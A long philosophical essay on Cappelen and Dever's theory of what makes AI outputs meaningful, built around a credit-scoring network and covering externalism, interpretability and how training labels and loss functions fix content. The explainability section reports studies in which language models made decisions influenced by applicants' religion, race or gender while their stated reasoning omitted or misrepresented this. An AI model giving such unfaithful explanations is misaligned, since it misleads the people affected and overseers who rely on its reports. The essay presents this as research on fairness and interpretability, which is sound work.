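# Cappelen and Dever's theory of how AI outputs get their meaning

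## What the proposal explains and how its method works

In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever propose a theory of why the outputs of artificial intelligence systems mean what they mean. Philosophers of language have long asked what connects a word such as "Paris" with a particular city. Cappelen and Dever ask the same about the outputs of neural networks, programs that learn a task by adjusting a very large number of internal numerical settings. They think that existing theories about human words will apply to these programs once the parts that fit only humans are removed.

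In Cappelen and Dever's running example, Lucie applies for a mortgage through her bank's online form, and within minutes the bank turns her down because her credit score, 550, is too low. The score came from a neural network called SmartCredit, whose output in other passages of the book is the verdict that Lucie is a high risk. When Lucie asks what the output means, the bank says it is an assessment of her creditworthiness. But the machine only took in numbers and produced another number, and she wants to know what makes that number an assessment of her credit, rather than of something else or of nothing at all. She suspects that the answer lies in how SmartCredit works.

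A lender today might well tell Lucie more. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) notes that declined applicants in most jurisdictions have a right to learn the reason. Researchers now use language models to write these explanations. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) reproduces one that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote for a case in a German credit dataset. The letter gives a 70% likelihood of credit risk, above the 25% limit for approval, attributes this mainly to the length of the loan, and suggests a term closer to 18 months. An applicant could act on that, but the explanation rests on the assumption that the 70% is a likelihood of credit risk, which is what Lucie was asking about.

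### Why the authors look outside the network

Content is what a word, sentence, thought or output is about or says. Semantics assigns contents to expressions. Metasemantics, Cappelen and Dever's subject, is the theory of what makes an expression have the content it has. David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, illustrates the difference with the plus sign. It is a fact of semantics that "+" means addition, and a metasemantic explanation might be that a community uses the sign in a certain way.

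Externalism is the view that content depends partly on things outside the speaker, including the speaker's history, surroundings and community. Suppose a woman meets one of two identical twins, learns that his name is Tom, and later can't tell the brothers apart. Her "Tom" still refers to the twin she met, because of that meeting. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a Twin Earth where the liquid in the rivers looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical make-up. A speaker there may match an earthling in every inner respect, yet that speaker's word "water" refers to the other liquid. Similarly, someone who can't distinguish elms from beeches can still say something false about elms, because other speakers, some of whom know trees, use the two words for different trees.

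Cappelen and Dever claim that the content of AI outputs must be explained in this external way. On their view, Lucie should start with SmartCredit's relations to the world rather than with the network's computations. These relations include how it was trained, which borrowers' records it was trained on, and how people use its scores.

Conventional software makes the opposite view tempting. Take a program that picks out prime numbers. A programmer wrote its steps, and a reader of the code can follow the tests by which it rules a number out. It seems natural to say that the output means "prime" because primality is what those steps compute. SmartCredit permits no such reading. Training set its weights little by little, and none of them carries a label such as "income" or "missed payment". A patient reader could follow every multiplication, learn exactly how 550 came out, and still not know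 that 550 was a credit score. Nothing in the arithmetic would change if the same inputs happened to encode blood tests. (Strictly speaking, even the prime-number program needs some help from outside, since something has to make its strings of bits stand for numbers.)

Cappelen and Dever compare the meaning of AI outputs with the value of money. A chemist can analyse a banknote's fibres and ink without learning why it can buy lunch, which depends on an authority issuing it and a population accepting it. The comparison is a good one, though a note's physical properties still matter, since it has to be durable and hard to forge. Cappelen and Dever likewise concede that a system's internal states help determine what its outputs mean, but they argue that those states can't fully determine it.

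Much of the case for externalism about AI rests on the case for externalism about humans. Chalmers reports that on the most popular theories of mental content, a person's beliefs depend on the environment, and it would be odd if a network's weights could determine content on their own when a human brain can't. A philosopher who rejects externalism about people will find little here that compels them to accept it about machines.

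### Anthropocentric abstraction

Cappelen and Dever's other main claim is that, even if externalism is right, existing externalist theories can't be applied to SmartCredit as they stand, because philosophers wrote them with human speakers in mind and built human details into the conditions for meaning.

In Saul Kripke's account of names, for instance, someone gives a thing its name, and later speakers intend to use the name as they heard it. Other theories tie the content of a state to what natural selection favoured it for. SmartCredit fits neither. It has no eyes, has never met Lucie, and has no obvious intentions about how to use her name. It also has no biological ancestors and takes no part in conversations where speakers pick up words from one another. A theory that requires any of these things implies that SmartCredit's output has no content, perhaps only because the theory's author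 was thinking about people.

Cappelen and Dever's proposed remedy, which they call anthropocentric abstraction, is to remove the merely human details from a theory of meaning so that it can also cover machines. The easiest example is natural selection, whose role in the theory is to supply a history in which a state survived because of something it did. Training supplies a history of the same general kind, because it keeps the settings that reduce error and alters the others. So one can replace "evolution" in the theory with a wider notion of selection that includes human evolution as one instance.

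It is easy to abstract too little, which leaves in the theory a condition that only animals can meet, or too much, which puts meaning everywhere. If all that remains of the selection theory is that a state goes along with some condition in the world, then tree rings mean the age of the tree and wet pavements mean rain. Such signs can't be mistaken in the way that a credit assessment can, and Lucie wants to be able to say that SmartCredit assessed her wrongly. Requiring the theory to leave room for error is a useful check, but it doesn't by itself settle how far to abstract.

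Put as a procedure, the method runs as follows.

1. Pick an externalist theory that does well for some part of human language or thought.
2. Find the conditions in it that a machine fails to meet.
3. Abstract: replace each of these with a more general condition, of which the human version is a special case.
4. List the choices that remain. One can usually generalise a human detail in several directions, and the results may assign different contents to the same output.
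5. Choose among them by a higher principle. This takes a meta-metasemantics, a theory of why one metasemantics rather than another is correct for a given speaker or system. The authors' candidate is the interpreter's knowledge principle, which favours the version that gives the people interpreting the system the most knowledge.

Without the last step, a theorist could abstract in whatever direction gave the answer they already wanted. Even with it, the outcome may not look familiar. In a later chapter, *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (2024), Cappelen and Dever argue that AI systems get their contents in ways that are to some extent alien to ours.

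Cappelen and Dever sketch what abstracted versions of several theories might look like, without endorsing any one of them. Nikhil Mahant, who reviewed their book for *Philosophical Quarterly*, describes it as offering "high-level, framework observations" about how such an account should proceed. That seems right, and they would probably not object. Mahant also identifies the premise that the whole project depends on, which is that AI outputs seem to have the same contents as the corresponding human utterances and texts. This premise suits a chatbot's English sentences better than it suits SmartCredit's output, because a bare "550" has a corresponding human utterance only after somebody has decided to read it as a credit score.

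AI outputs may seem to have content without having any. Cappelen and Dever say they have not refuted the sceptic, who can hold, for example, that outputs are only evidence, as smoke is evidence of fire. Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye have since defended the sceptical side in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that literal meaning requires certain kinds of intention and that language models cannot plausibly have the right kinds. They reject the externalist reply that deference, letting one's word mean whatever it means when another speaker uses it, could stand in for the missing intentions. On their view, a theory that abstracts away from intentions leaves out something that meaning requires. Cappelen and Dever's method cannot settle this dispute neutrally, because it assumes that there is content to explain.

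In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), Cappelen and Dever defend a bolder thesis than before, that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent. Their 2021 method doesn't require this thesis and could apply to SmartCredit even if SmartCredit has no mind.

### Does an explanation need the inside of the network?

Cappelen and Dever suspect that their externalist claim has a practical consequence for explainable AI, the branch of research that tries to make the decisions of AI systems understandable to the people they affect. Much of this research involves examining the inside of the network. Cappelen and Dever point out that people explain themselves every day without knowing anything about their neurons. A human loan officer who knows no neuroscience can still tell Lucie why the bank refused her. Explanation therefore does not require knowledge of internal workings, and Cappelen and Dever are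 tempted to conclude that internal structure is irrelevant to explainable AI.

Even if an explanation doesn't need facts about internal states, it doesn't follow that those facts are irrelevant. A parent who can feel by touch that a child has a fever doesn't need a thermometer, but its reading is still relevant. Cappelen and Dever also concede that internal states partly determine what an output means. If they do, and an explanation has to get the meaning right, then facts about those states can bear on the explanation.

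Another reason to distrust the comparison with neurons is that people got into the habit of leaving neurons out of their explanations partly because they knew too little about them. We are less ignorant about AI systems. Chalmers makes the point through David Lewis, who asked in 1974 how one could work out a man's beliefs, desires and meanings from all the physical facts about him. Lewis admitted that this was no real-life task, since nobody has all those facts. Chalmers observes that with an AI system, we can have near-full knowledge of the algorithm and can find out what the system would do under other conditions.

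Language models also have a poor record of explaining their own decisions. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven models make simulated decisions on hiring, loans and university admissions, and looked for factors that changed the decisions without appearing among the stated reasons. Claude Sonnet 4 approved one loan application and rejected another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. In its reasoning, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as tolerable in the approval and as an insurmountable concern in the rejection. Across 2,500 inputs, applicants from minority religions had an approval rate 3.7 percentage points higher, and when the decision flipped, only 12.4% of the responses cited religion as a reason. If explainable AI is modelled on the human loan officer, its explanations still need to be checked.

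However, the check doesn't require opening the network, which supports Cappelen and Dever on this point. Arcuschin and colleagues varied the inputs and counted the decisions. The check on the specimen loan letter was similar. It compared the letter with SHAP values, which estimate how much each input raised or lowered the prediction and can be computed from inputs and outputs alone. The letter was entirely right about the values, directions and ranking of the inputs it mentioned. So opening the network is still "unnecessary" for many of the explanations an applicant would want.

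"Irrelevant" is harder to defend. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave language models résumés to screen, along with realistic details about the employer. The models favoured Black over White candidates and female over male candidates, with interview rates differing by up to 12% between groups, but their written reasoning showed no sign of this. Karvonen and Marks averaged a model's internal activations over inputs that signalled one group, did the same for the other group, and used the difference between the averages as a direction representing race or gender. As the model ran, they shifted its activations to a neutral midpoint along that direction. This reduced the gap to under 1% in most cases and under 2.5% in all.

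One of Karvonen and Marks's experiments bears even more closely on explanation. They removed the names from résumés and added an affiliation with a college, either a historically Black one such as Morehouse or a mostly White one such as Georgetown. The models still showed a bias, but their decisions alone didn't settle whether they were responding to race, since a college also signals prestige and region. Karvonen and Marks's strongest evidence for race is that the bias shrank when they neutralised the race direction, which they had extracted from a separate set of examples. This fact about the models' internals helped to choose between explanations that the decisions had left open.

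An externalist can reasonably reply that Karvonen and Marks found the race direction by sorting inputs according to the race they signalled, so its label came from a relation between the network's states and something outside them. The experiment therefore has little bearing on the claim about content. It shows that an internal state can help to explain a decision once outside relations have given that state its label.

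The same division of labour appears in work on training models to report on themselves. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to reproduce the answers given by existing interpretability methods. One task was to describe a feature, meaning a direction in the model's internal activity, by the kind of text that activates it. On features held back from training, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored about 76 out of 100 for agreement with the reference descriptions. Copying the description of the most similar known feature scored about 59, and prompting the untrained model scored 40. Models generally described their own internals better than other models did, even more capable ones. A better loan officer may be possible, but the answers used for training in this work came from examining the models' internals.

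Chalmers would go further in that direction. He is interested in interpretability, which serves theorists, rather than explainability, which serves ordinary people such as patients and loan applicants. He wants to build a "thought log", a running record of what a system in effect believes and wants. He gives a case close to Lucie's: a system may represent that a certain group is often denied loans, or it may have the denial of those loans as a goal. The same concepts are active in both cases, but the difference matters greatly. No current method can reliably identify such attitudes, and Chalmers expects the project to take decades. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) think that methods that examine a system's internals are too fragile to show beliefs or desires at all. They would ground interpretation in demanding tests of behaviour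 across many contexts, which partly supports Cappelen and Dever, but they would still give internal tools a supporting role.

Chalmers also treats externalism as a difficulty for his own project, because inspecting a network alone can't reveal contents that depend on its environment. One of his remedies is to give the interpreter facts about the environment as well as the algorithm, so he agrees with Cappelen and Dever that part of the answer lies in the environment. Another is to settle for narrow content, which depends only on internal states, and to replace "water" with a description such as "the clear liquid around here". For SmartCredit, the description might be "high on whatever quantity the training records tracked", but that wouldn't tell Lucie whether the quantity was her creditworthiness.

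## Choosing a theory of meaning for a machine

An externalist who wants to tell Lucie what her score means can choose from several theories. One might base the score's meaning on the repayment records SmartCredit learned from, and another on how the bank uses the score. These theories could give the score different meanings, so the externalist has to explain which outside facts count and why.

### Three questions about "Aristotle"

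*Making AI Intelligible* uses the name "Aristotle" to introduce the problem. The name refers to a particular Greek philosopher, which is a fact of semantics. Metasemantics explains why it refers to him. On Kripke's account, the name refers to him because a chain of uses leads from him down to us. But most speakers also associate the name with a description, such as "the tutor of Alexander the Great", and it might have referred to whoever fits that description. We need a meta-metasemantics to explain why the chain, rather than the description, determines what the name refers to.

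Cappelen and Dever look for this explanation in our reasons for attributing content. We say what people's words and thoughts are about because this helps explain what they do, how they reason and how they learn from one another. If one theory assigns contents that can help explain these things and a rival theory doesn't, that is a reason to prefer the first.

In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever suggest how one might choose a theory of reference for names, which we use to pass on information and build up knowledge about distant things that we track only imperfectly. If a name referred to whoever fit the speaker's description, a student who knew Aristotle only as Alexander's tutor would be using "Aristotle" to talk about whoever tutored Alexander. If historians found that the tutor was somebody else, the student would turn out to have been talking about that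 other man, and a teacher who tried to correct the mistake would be changing the subject. If a name instead refers through the chain of speakers who passed it down, the student and the teacher are talking about the same man, however wrong either is about him, and each can add to what the other knows.

One could object that this only shows it would be convenient if names worked through chains. Cappelen and Dever can reply that "content" is our term for whatever plays this explanatory role, so a relation that plays it badly is a poor candidate for what determines content. That seems reasonable, but it makes the answer depend on which roles we want content to play, and people can disagree about those.

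### From the speaker's knowledge to the interpreter's

Cappelen and Dever adapt their principle for choosing between theories from the philosopher Timothy Williamson. The older principle of charity tells an interpreter to assign contents that make a speaker's beliefs mostly true, whereas Williamson's tells the interpreter to maximise the speaker's knowledge. In an example from *Making AI Intelligible*, Alex is looking at Bea and forms many beliefs about her. Most of them are false of Bea but happen to be true of Ceres, with whom Alex has no contact. Charity would assign the beliefs to Ceres, but Williamson's principle would assign them to Bea, because Alex can learn about Bea by looking at her and has no way of knowing anything about Ceres.

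"She" obviously refers to Bea, the woman Alex is looking at. But suppose Alex has twenty beliefs he would express using "she". He can see that the woman is standing up and wearing a red coat, and the other eighteen beliefs, about her job, her childhood and so on, are wild guesses. Two of the beliefs are true if "she" refers to Bea, but eighteen are true if it refers to Ceres, who is sitting at home in a jumper, so an interpreter who maximises true belief has to choose Ceres.

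On a principle that maximises knowledge, Alex's beliefs are about Bea. Alex can see her, so the two beliefs about standing up and the red coat count as knowledge about her. The eighteen guesses are true of Ceres only by luck, so taking the beliefs to be about Ceres gives Alex no knowledge. Knowing about something requires a suitable connection with it, so the principle favours the things a speaker is in touch with, without specifying that the connection must run through eyesight or a chain of names. This is useful if we hope to apply the principle to machines.

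Williamson's principle, however, concerns the knowledge of the one being interpreted, and SmartCredit may not know anything. If it doesn't, it knows equally little under every assignment of contents, so the principle can't be used to choose between them. Cappelen and Dever therefore consider the knowledge of the people reading the output instead, which gives them the interpreter's knowledge principle. They later describe this change as another anthropocentric abstraction, because human speakers are usually knowers, while an AI system may be more of a tool for expanding what we know.

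The change doesn't affect the verdict about Alex. A listener who hears all twenty judgements can learn about Bea's coat but can't learn about Ceres's childhood from lucky guesses. Getting knowledge from something that has none isn't strange, since people learn their weight from bathroom scales.

Cappelen and Dever admit that we have interests other than knowledge, and that these could support a different principle. A bank may care mostly about profit and an applicant mostly about fair treatment. If each adopted a principle to match, they might assign different contents to the same score. The principle was meant to stop theorists from abstracting towards whatever answer they already wanted, but it can do that only for theorists who agree on what they want from AI.

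### How strange can a theory of meaning be?

Cappelen and Dever's 2021 method is to look for one generalised theory that covers both people and machines. Their chapter on alien metasemantics, posted by January 2022, considers the possibility that there is no such theory.

Cappelen and Dever begin with the claim that metasemantic facts are contingent. The classic arguments for externalism start from how we happen to speak. We judge that a name refers to the person at the start of the chain of uses, and we defer to experts when they correct us. Cappelen and Dever think an internalist theory would fit our language if we ignored the history of our names and never deferred to anyone. Content might also depend on different facts for different kinds of word, or for different speakers. They leave open whether our habits make externalism true of us or are only evidence for it. Saying that our habits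 make it true would plausibly assume internalism about what determines the right theory of meaning.

If the facts can vary this much, a machine's outputs could get their contents in a way that has no human counterpart. Cappelen and Dever's example is GPT-3, a language model that preceded ChatGPT. The conventions of English might fix what its sentences mean, or, because GPT-3 learned from text supplied by Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, what it means by "snow is white" might depend on how the archive's software extracts and stores text. Even a theory this odd could assign familiar contents to GPT-3's sentences.

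Once we allow alien metasemantics, theories on which things can have meaning in nonhuman ways, it is hard to know which ones to rule out. Suppose someone claims that their pet rock is saying that it's snowing. A friend objects that the rock has no beliefs or intentions, takes part in no conventions and stands in no chain of uses. The owner replies that those are human ways of meaning something, and that rocks do it by having quartz crystals in certain places. Cappelen and Dever find this reply unconvincing and conclude that anyone who proposes an alien metasemantics has to explain why it is a theory of meaning at all.

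The nature of content can sometimes supply the explanation. Cappelen and Dever compare content with a recession. A recession is a slowdown in economic growth, so creatures without banks, jobs or money could still have one if their bartering changed in the right way, but everyone's needing a haircut couldn't be a recession. Similarly, if contents are truth conditions, a metasemantics has to be based on something that could produce differences in truth conditions, such as a creature's different reactions to different situations. The positions of the crystals don't provide such differences, because they stay the same whatever the weather.

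This test assumes that we and the machine share a notion of content, but we may not share one with Cappelen and Dever's Economic AI, an obscure system designed to help guide the global economy. In their story, the contents of its outputs are probability distributions over sets of strategies for playing certain games. The outputs have these contents because of the simulation games the system plays, internally and with other systems, and because of how stock indices typically react to the outputs. Someone could accept all these facts and still wonder why the distributions should count as contents.

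Cappelen and Dever turn to meta-metasemantics. They suggest that the point of content for humans is to let us assess actions and steps between thoughts as rational or irrational. The Economic AI doesn't act or revise beliefs as people do, but given its design, we should assess it by how well it guides the economy and how well it configures itself to spot opportunities to do so. If attributing the distributions makes the best sense of the system as something to assess this way, the distributions do roughly the job for it that contents do for us, whereas nothing comparable is true of the rock.

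The example shows what such an argument would look like, but Cappelen and Dever suppose that this attribution makes the best sense of the system. Showing this for a real system would take most of the effort. One would also have to show that the attribution adds something to the assessment, since an economist could measure how well the system guided the economy without assigning its outputs any content.

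The argument also depends on the machine resembling us in the relevant ways. Wittgenstein wrote that if a lion could talk, we could not understand him. Cappelen and Dever are fairly optimistic about lions, because lions share many of our concerns. In this chapter they think that even the most sophisticated AI plausibly lacks beliefs, desires and direct control of a body. But it contains neural networks, sorts its inputs into categories much as we do, and exists because people wanted it for some purpose.

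If a machine had nothing like action, or nothing like the handling of evidence, Cappelen and Dever would go up another level. They would ask what roles action and rational assessment play for us, then look for something in the machine that plays those roles. If this failed, they could go up again. They see no limit in principle, though they don't work out an example. They allow that we might eventually conclude that talk of content doesn't apply to such a machine.

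### Eklund's objections

In *AI and Alien Languages*, Matti Eklund grants for the sake of argument that AI systems use language, but questions much of this structure. The paper is the sixth chapter of *Communicating with AI*, a collection edited by Cappelen and Rachel Sterken that Oxford University Press announced for about 29 September 2026. Eklund's posted draft is still marked "work in progress", so the published wording may differ.

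Eklund thinks that Cappelen and Dever overstate how contingent externalism is. He accepts that there could be people whose word "water" applied to the liquid on Twin Earth as well as to ours, because a description they associate with the word settles what it refers to. But perhaps no creature can have thoughts or meaningful symbols without the right relations to its environment. In that case, some form of externalism is true of every possible speaker, and only the details vary. Eklund notes that Cappelen seems to have made this point elsewhere.

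Cappelen and Dever could accept this correction, and it would strengthen their position. If externalism were true of us only because we defer to experts and respect the history of names, it would be unclear why it should apply to SmartCredit, which does neither. If externalism instead holds for anything with content, it applies to SmartCredit too, provided that SmartCredit's outputs have content. Their method requires only that the details can differ between people and machines, which Eklund accepts.

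Eklund's objection to the hierarchy is more serious. If something determines what our words mean, and something else determines that it does so, we can go on asking the same question forever. Cappelen and Dever anticipate this in *Making AI Intelligible* and reply that they "endorse this endless hierarchy of theorizing". They say human beings can follow it only so far, but that this practical limit doesn't mark the end of interesting inquiry. Eklund answers that the difficulty isn't only practical, because Cappelen and Dever themselves describe metasemantics as concerning what makes things mean what they do. An endless series of levels is therefore an endless chain of dependence. Many philosophers think such chains are impossible, and even those who don't may doubt that meaning involves one.

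A footnote in the later chapter provides material for a better reply. Cappelen and Dever distinguish two ways of understanding meta-metasemantics. It might explain what makes the metasemantic facts hold, which leads to Eklund's chain, or it might fill in conditions that the metasemantics left unstated. If we say that a match lit because someone struck it, and then add that oxygen was present, we explain the fire more fully without going up a level. Cappelen and Dever stay neutral between the two readings. The regress gives them a good reason to choose the second, but it would then be hard to see what it could mean to ascend through further levels without limit.

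Eklund prefers a simpler picture, in which a general metasemantics would explain what determines the meaning of any expression in any language, and theories of particular languages would follow as special cases. In the same way, the law of gravitation covers falling bodies on the Moon without being a higher-order fact about how things fall there. Eklund suggests that Williamson's principle may be a general metasemantics of this kind, and that it looks higher-order only because one can derive narrower theories from it.

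Cappelen and Dever consider something similar in another footnote, and wonder whether the disagreement is about much more than terminology. They worry that a single theory of everything with content might obscure interesting patterns within particular areas. The two sides nearly agree on this point, and the method doesn't need the hierarchy. Someone choosing between theories of what SmartCredit's score means needs a principle for choosing, whether it is higher-level than those theories or only covers more cases.

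Still, the question is more than terminological for the interpreter's knowledge principle, because a general metasemantics has to be true of every possible speaker. It can't use the speaker's knowledge to fix what Alex means and the reader's knowledge to fix what SmartCredit's output means, unless a single formula covers both. It also can't change with what we want from AI, which makes the admission about other interests harder to defend. Cappelen and Dever would have to argue that our interests affect only which principle we find useful, or else accept that those interests partly determine what outputs mean.

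Eklund also doubts that AI was needed to show that existing theories are too narrow, since the philosopher Donald Davidson's Swampman example already shows it. Swampman is a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a human being who came into existence by chance, with no evolutionary history. On a theory that requires such a history, he has no thoughts with content, which seems wrong. It doesn't matter that he is imaginary if the theory is supposed to hold in every possible case. Eklund argues that Swampman is an even better example than a machine because he is so much like us. With AI, a sceptic can say that we talk as if its outputs had content only because it is convenient.

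Eklund is right that Swampman is enough to show the need for a more general theory. The example also creates a further problem for Cappelen and Dever, which they discuss. If they replace evolution with a wider notion of selection that includes training, SmartCredit qualifies but Swampman still doesn't, because nothing has selected or trained him. A principle that maximises knowledge handles Swampman better, since he can presumably look around and learn that he is in a swamp. But the example doesn't help us choose a theory for a machine that has a training history and very little else in common with us.

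### If chatbots know things

The interpreter's knowledge principle rests partly on the thought that AI systems may not know anything. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever argue that ChatGPT knows a great deal. They start from what they take to be a plain observation, that it understands and answers questions. They add that a system that consistently answers a range of questions about a subject correctly must know something about it, and that anything that knows something also believes it. They use similar steps to argue that ChatGPT has intentions and goals, and that it reasons.

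One obvious objection is that ChatGPT has no evidence, and therefore no knowledge, because it can't look at the world. Cappelen and Dever reply that its training text is a form of contact with the world. They don't think the model simply takes in what is written, because it doesn't yet understand English during training. They tentatively suggest that the trained model's dispositions to continue a text in one way rather than another serve as its evidence. They compare these dispositions with a person's immediate sense that a string of words is ungrammatical, which we treat as evidence and which also results from long exposure to language. They allow that the model may have evidence only in an extended sense. The chapter on alien metasemantics already mentions this alternative to counting the reader's knowledge, which is to look for a more general state of tracking evidence, of which human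 knowledge is one instance.

If they are right about ChatGPT, the main reason for dropping Williamson's original principle no longer applies to the chatbot. An interpreter could ask which contents give it the most knowledge, just as with Alex. People do use chatbots to learn things, but this is a weak reason for counting only the users' knowledge. A court calls an expert witness so that the jury can learn something, but nobody concludes that the meaning of the witness's words depends on what the jury would learn.

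The argument doesn't extend to SmartCredit, which answers only one question and gives a number as its answer. Cappelen and Dever warn that what they say about ChatGPT may not hold for other AI systems. Their 2021 reason for looking to the interpreter therefore still applies to SmartCredit, but the interpreter may no longer be human. A language model that reads a credit score and writes the letter explaining it is interpreting the score. If language models can know things, Cappelen and Dever need a further reason to exclude this model's knowledge when determining what the score means.

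*Going Whole Hog* also changes what a metasemantics is for. In 2021, Cappelen and Dever expected the theories to help show how a machine's outputs could have content, but they no longer think that is the right approach. They argue that we know ChatGPT can use "Paris" to talk about Paris, and that we are far more confident of this than of any theory of reference. On their view, a theory has to fit that fact, and ChatGPT's abilities become evidence for externalism. A sceptic will deny that anyone has observed this. Even if we grant it, rival theories may all agree that "Paris" refers to Paris, so we would still need a way to choose between them.

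The interpreter's knowledge principle is also in some tension with the realism of the later book. Cappelen and Dever write there that people and language models really have states that are about things, and that this is why it is useful to treat them as if they do. Under the 2021 principle, usefulness to the interpreter instead helps determine which contents a system has. The two views are compatible if the principle selects a theory and the facts that theory cites give the outputs real contents. But a realist about ChatGPT's mind has less reason to want its contents to depend on what its readers stand to learn.

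## What a trained classifier's label means

SmartCredit's verdict on Lucie means that she is a high risk, but the words on the loan officer's screen don't give it that meaning. Cappelen and Dever point out in their chapter on alien metasemantics that a system can print "Lucie is high risk" without its output meaning that Lucie is high risk. A programmer could make the same output appear as "approve" by editing one line of the display code, without changing the network's computation. *Making AI Intelligible* therefore looks for the verdict's meaning in how the network came to produce it, using Kripke's theory of names as a model.

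### From baptism to training

In Kripke's theory, someone introduces a name in a baptism, typically in the presence of the thing named. Speakers then pass the name on in a chain of transmission, and somebody at the far end of the chain uses it. Kripke gave a similar account of words like "gold", in which the baptism involves samples and the word applies to whatever is of the same kind as the samples. This second account is the closer model for "high risk", which is a predicate and applies to many applicants.

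SmartCredit has none of these in their human form, since it meets no borrowers, picks up no words in conversation and has no apparent intention to use "high risk" as others do. But the theory needs a baptism only to tie an expression to a thing or property. Cappelen and Dever call this anchoring, and suggest that training can do it. Suppose the bank's staff mark each past applicant's file by hand as high or low risk. Training on these marks continues until the network gives one output for nearly all the files marked high risk and another for the rest. On the machine version of Kripke's theory, the first output means "high risk" because training tied it to that property. Copying the finished weights to the bank's computers can then stand in for the chain of transmission, and running the network on Lucie's form is the present use.

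One might object that this leaves out an intention Kripke thought essential. Hattiangadi and Schoubye, in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, quote his condition that a person who receives a name must "intend when he learns it to use it with the same reference". Cappelen and Dever have a fair reply in SmartCredit's case. Kripke's condition is about borrowing a word from somebody else, whereas SmartCredit's output gets its content from the system's own labelled training cases, and a copy of its weights continues the same history, much as a person keeps a word overnight. This reply wouldn't work for a language model that learned from text without such labels. Even for SmartCredit it is incomplete, because the staff who marked the files already had the concept of high risk, and SmartCredit is connected to that property through them.

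### What the labelled cases have in common

Training ties the output to a property, but it isn't obvious which one. It could be the property that the cases labelled "high risk" actually share, or the property the labeller meant to mark.

When some labels are wrong, the property shared by everyone given a label differs from the property the labeller meant to mark. Cappelen and Dever consider a training set with three mislabelled applicants. If, say, all three were reliable borrowers whom a clerk marked as high risk by mistake, then not everyone with that label is high risk. They are all either high risk or one of those three people, but it would be absurd to take that as the meaning of SmartCredit's verdict. If the content is instead what the clerk meant to mark, the verdict means "high risk" and the three labels are errors.

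A defender of the first option can say that the property only has to be one that most of the cases share. Even if a few of the original samples of gold were pyrite, the word "gold" still refers to gold, and including the pyrite was a mistake. This accounts for three bad labels among thousands, but not for a systematic error. Suppose the clerk marked everybody from a certain postcode as high risk, and these applicants make up half of those with the label. The property that fits the cases best is now "high risk or from that postcode". If the output means that, then the verdict is true of a reliable borrower from the postcode, who has no grounds for complaint. I assume most people would say instead that the machine was repeating the clerk's mistake.

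Training cases may also be invented. A bank with too few defaulters on its books could have its staff write files for imaginary ones, who never borrow money and so never fail to repay it. This is no problem if the labeller's intention fixes the label's content, since the labeller can intend to mark high risk in a made-up file. If what the cases share fixes the content instead, the account needs repair. One could say that the cases share the kind of financial record with which a real person would probably default.

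Even in a large set of real, perfectly labelled cases, those with the same label share too many properties to settle which one the label means. The applicants marked high risk are all high risk, but they are also all "high risk and filed before the end of training". This is close to a puzzle that Kripke found in Wittgenstein. Every sum a person has ever done fits addition, but it also fits a rule that agrees with addition up to some large number and then gives the answer 5. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026), which applies the puzzle to language models, distinguishes it from the general worry about induction. The puzzle is about what makes a network's answer right, and it remains even though we may be able to predict perfectly well what the network will do with the next file. The network's dispositions can't settle this by themselves, because it is also disposed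 to make mistakes.

So the labeller's intention looks like the better choice, but its authority must have limits. Cappelen and Dever elsewhere imagine a perverse programmer. Such a person might privately decide that the output should mean "left-handed". The bank would still use it to predict defaults, and it would be odd if the programmer's decision meant that all the loan officers were misreading it. Presumably the intention counts only if the training carries it out. For some systems, nobody has the relevant intention. Cappelen and Dever say that a credit system needs our contents, because we built it to answer a question we had already asked. They contrast it with a data-mining system that searches hospital records, weather data and many other sources for the reason people in some community are dying younger. The factor it finds may not fit any category we have, in which case no labeller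 could have had it in mind.

### How the scoring of errors could matter

Training also needs a measure of error, and programmers have several to choose from. Let *p* be the probability that the network gives to an applicant's being high risk, and let *y* be 1 if the applicant really is high risk and 0 if not. For a single case, two common measures are:

Brier score = (*p* − *y*)² + ((1 − *p*) − (1 − *y*))²

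Log loss = −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log (1 − *p*)]

For a whole training set, one takes the average over the cases. A lower result is better on both. (The log-loss formula printed in *Making AI Intelligible* lacks the minus sign at the front. Logarithms of numbers below 1 are negative, so without it the worst predictions would get the lowest scores.)

Cappelen and Dever compare two bad predictions about an applicant who is high risk. If the network gives a 0.01 probability of high risk, the Brier score is 0.99² + 0.99², or 1.9602. If it gives 0.001, the score is 1.996002, which is barely worse, and the maximum is 2. The log loss, using base 10, rises from 2 to 3 and has no upper limit. Training on log loss therefore discourages confident errors much more strongly than training on the Brier score.

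In their example, this difference could affect whether the output means "high risk" or "bitcoin speculator or high-risk non-speculator". The second description differs from the first only in that it also covers speculators who would repay.

A made-up example shows how the score could have this effect. The files of 100 bitcoin speculators show no other sign of risk. Forty of the speculators are high risk, but nothing in the files shows which forty. The network is crude, and can only ignore the speculation and give everyone 0.01, or react strongly to it and give everyone 0.9. The last row of the table is for a more flexible network that can give them all 0.4.

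| Probability given to every speculator | Average Brier score | Average log loss (base 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

Training on the Brier score would lead the crude network to ignore speculation, and training on log loss would lead it to flag every speculator. If it flags all hundred speculators, "bitcoin speculator or high-risk non-speculator" matches its output for every one of them, while "high risk" is wrong about sixty. If it ignores speculation, "high risk" is wrong about forty of them and the longer description is wrong about all hundred.

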